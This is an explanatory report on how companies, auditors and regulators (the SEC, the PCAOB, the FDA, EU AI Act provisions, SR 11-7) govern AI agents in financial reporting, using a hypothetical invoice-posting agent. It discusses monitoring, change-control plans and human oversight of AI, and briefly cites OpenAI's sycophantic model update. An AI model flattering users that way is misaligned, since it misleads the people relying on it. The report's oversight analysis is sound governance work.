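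The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US public company auditors, warns of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting systems. The invoice company knows about the agent it set up, but it may not know that an update to its accounting software added an AI feature that suggests which account to charge. Its list of AI systems and its tests would then omit that feature. Change management can help if whoever approves a software update has to ask whether it adds or alters any AI.

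### What the SEC and the PCAOB have said

Neither US regulator had issued detailed rules on AI in financial reporting by early December 2026. Earlier that year, the SEC's accounting staff were considering a set of reminders and had decided against prescriptive guidance for the time being because the technology was changing so quickly, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*.

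The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on 3 December. Its title ends with "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. President Trump wants to rename the technology and said in late November that the SEC planned to make the term mandatory (Bramwell, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, 2026).

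Hohl's main point is that management can't transfer its responsibility for accurate financial statements and effective controls to a technology supplier. The Chinese business outlet 观点新媒体 summarises Hohl's statement in *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). Hohl says companies should govern AI tools through their existing control frameworks and have people review more of a system's work while its reliability is unproven. They may gradually stop checking every output as it appears, but they can't remove human oversight, and management remains responsible throughout for the system's design, deployment, output and monitoring.

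The statement allows the invoice company to post small invoices without individual review, provided that it has evidence that the agent is reliable and keeps monitoring it. If a silent update doubles the error rate in November, the company can't excuse the errors to the SEC by blaming the vendor. But the statement makes management responsible for monitoring a model whose vendor may not announce updates and, at least as summarised, doesn't explain how management should find out about them.

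The PCAOB has been under pressure to say more about AI. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear, principles-based guidance (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). By May 2026, commenters had sent dozens of letters urging the board to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

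The PCAOB's agenda includes AI only as a subject for research and staff guidance. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists five current projects to change standards, on letters to underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, illegal acts and going concern. None is mainly about AI, though the fraud project may deal with developments in technology. Staff plan guidance for auditors on how a company's use of AI affects the audit. Until that guidance appears, auditors have to apply AS 2201, including its rule on relying on earlier tests of unchanged controls, to systems the rule wasn't designed for.

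In audits of calendar year 2026, an auditor who tests a company's controls over electronic information must include any relevant IT general controls, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. The requirement comes from recent amendments about auditors' use of technology to analyse data, which CalCPA notes don't address AI specifically. The invoice company's auditor may still have to check more closely who can alter the electronic invoices and order data that the agent reads.

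PCAOB inspectors have also criticised audit firms' own use of AI. Some firms used it to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they had assessed false alarms. CalCPA points out that the missing documentation is a deficiency even if the AI's results were right. An auditor whose own files have been criticised for this will probably expect better records from a client.

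If the invoice company's controls failed badly enough, it would have to disclose a material weakness. To decide whether it had one, the company would have to consider what the agent could have posted as well as what it did post. A hard limit in the posting tool and a daily cap would therefore count in the company's favour.

Such disclosures don't reliably show how often AI is the cause. A company whose developer changed an agent's prompt without approval could truthfully report a weakness in "change management over certain IT systems" without mentioning AI. Lesser deficiencies needn't appear in the annual report. A search of annual reports for "artificial intelligence" would therefore miss some cases and include companies that mention AI only as a general risk.

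### How other regulators deal with systems that change

Regulators and auditors in other fields had to decide how long an approval stays valid before those in accounting did, and medical devices offer the clearest model. A device maker normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

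The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, describes a plan with three parts. The maker lists the changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Assessing them together is sensible, because each part of OpenAI's sycophantic update had looked beneficial when tested alone.

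The invoice company could write a similar plan for its agent:

| Change | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| New snapshot from the same vendor | No more than 12 errors in 2,000 invoices, and a separate test of 300 with unlisted freight charges |
| Rewording of the system prompt | The same tests, with a colleague's review of the text |
| Higher limit in the posting tool | Outside the plan, so the finance director has to approve it |
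| Permission to create purchase orders | Outside the plan, and probably never allowed |

The finance director would approve the plan once, and a developer's colleague could approve each routine change under it. The external auditor can't take the FDA's role, because an auditor who approved the tests would later be auditing their own decision. The auditor can still examine the plan and check whether the company followed it.

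The plan has the same weakness as COSO's Principle 9. It assumes that its author decides when the change happens, which is usually true for a device maker but often untrue for a customer of a hosted model.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's main requirements. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented don't count. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's duties.

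These duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, like the Act's logging duties. They probably won't apply to the invoice agent, but they would apply to an agent that screened job applicants. If that agent's provider replaced the underlying model without having planned for it, the provider would have to test whether the new model affected compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirement. The rule therefore gives providers a good reason to plan for model replacements from the start, though they would still need to run regression tests.

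Banks have long used models that they didn't build. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have someone independent of a model's developers test it, to monitor it in use, and to compare its predictions with what happened. Banks had to do this for purchased models too, even where the vendor kept the details secret, and needed a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew a model. These practices would all suit the invoice agent. The regulators revised the guidance in 2026, so a bank that wants to apply it to an agent should first check whether the new text covers generative and agentic AI.

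Change management begins with a ticket, whereas under the 2011 approach a bank monitors a model whether or not anyone has changed it. The 2011 approach is therefore better at detecting a silent update or a supplier's move to quarterly billing. It also requires specialists, whom a large bank employs but the invoice company may not.

In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of security control overlays for AI systems, including overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which already includes controls for managing configurations, to a particular kind of system. The proposed overlays could give the invoice company a ready list of controls over who may alter a prompt or a tool. They would be less useful for showing whether an authorised change had made the agent worse at reading contracts, because that is a question of accuracy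 rather than security.

### Extend the old controls, or collect evidence all the time?

Hohl and COSO both hold that the existing principles are sound and only need to be extended to AI. There is a good case for this, since the 2013 framework doesn't depend on a particular technology and COSO had already applied it to software robots that follow fixed rules. A separate framework for AI would leave companies arguing about which framework governed an accounting system with an AI feature. Approval also makes somebody responsible. If a new prompt costs the company $40,000, the approval ticket shows who accepted the risk and on what evidence.

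Others think that approving changes at set points can't be the main source of assurance for a system that varies by itself and may change without a ticket. Deloitte comes closest to this view among the audit firms, though it too builds on the 2013 framework. COSO itself goes some way towards it by recommending that change control and monitoring become continuous or closer to it. It also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change. A company might replace a single pass-or-fail test with acceptable ranges for several measures at once, such as accuracy, bias, data leakage and how fast the model changes.

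Separate ranges would keep a good average from hiding errors on freight charges, but more measures produce more false alarms. If the company tracks ten unrelated measures each month, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which works out to nearly five months a year. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may take less care over a real one. Lowering the chance for each measure to 0.5% would reduce the monthly chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the company would miss more real changes.

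Continuous evidence also has to lead to a decision. Suppose the company allows an error rate of up to 2%, and November's sample suggests 2.6%. The head of accounts payable may argue that 3% is tolerable during a busy period. The monitoring achieves nothing if that person can raise the limit alone. Requiring a ticket, a reason and someone else's approval would apply the same procedure that governed the $5,000 limit in the company's old accounting system.

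The two sides therefore disagree less about what a company should do than about which evidence an auditor should trust more. When the company makes a change itself, such as a new prompt, a good test before release is more useful than a month of monitoring afterwards because it can stop errors from reaching the accounts. The auditor has no approval to examine if the vendor makes a change without notice, and can rely only on the monitoring.
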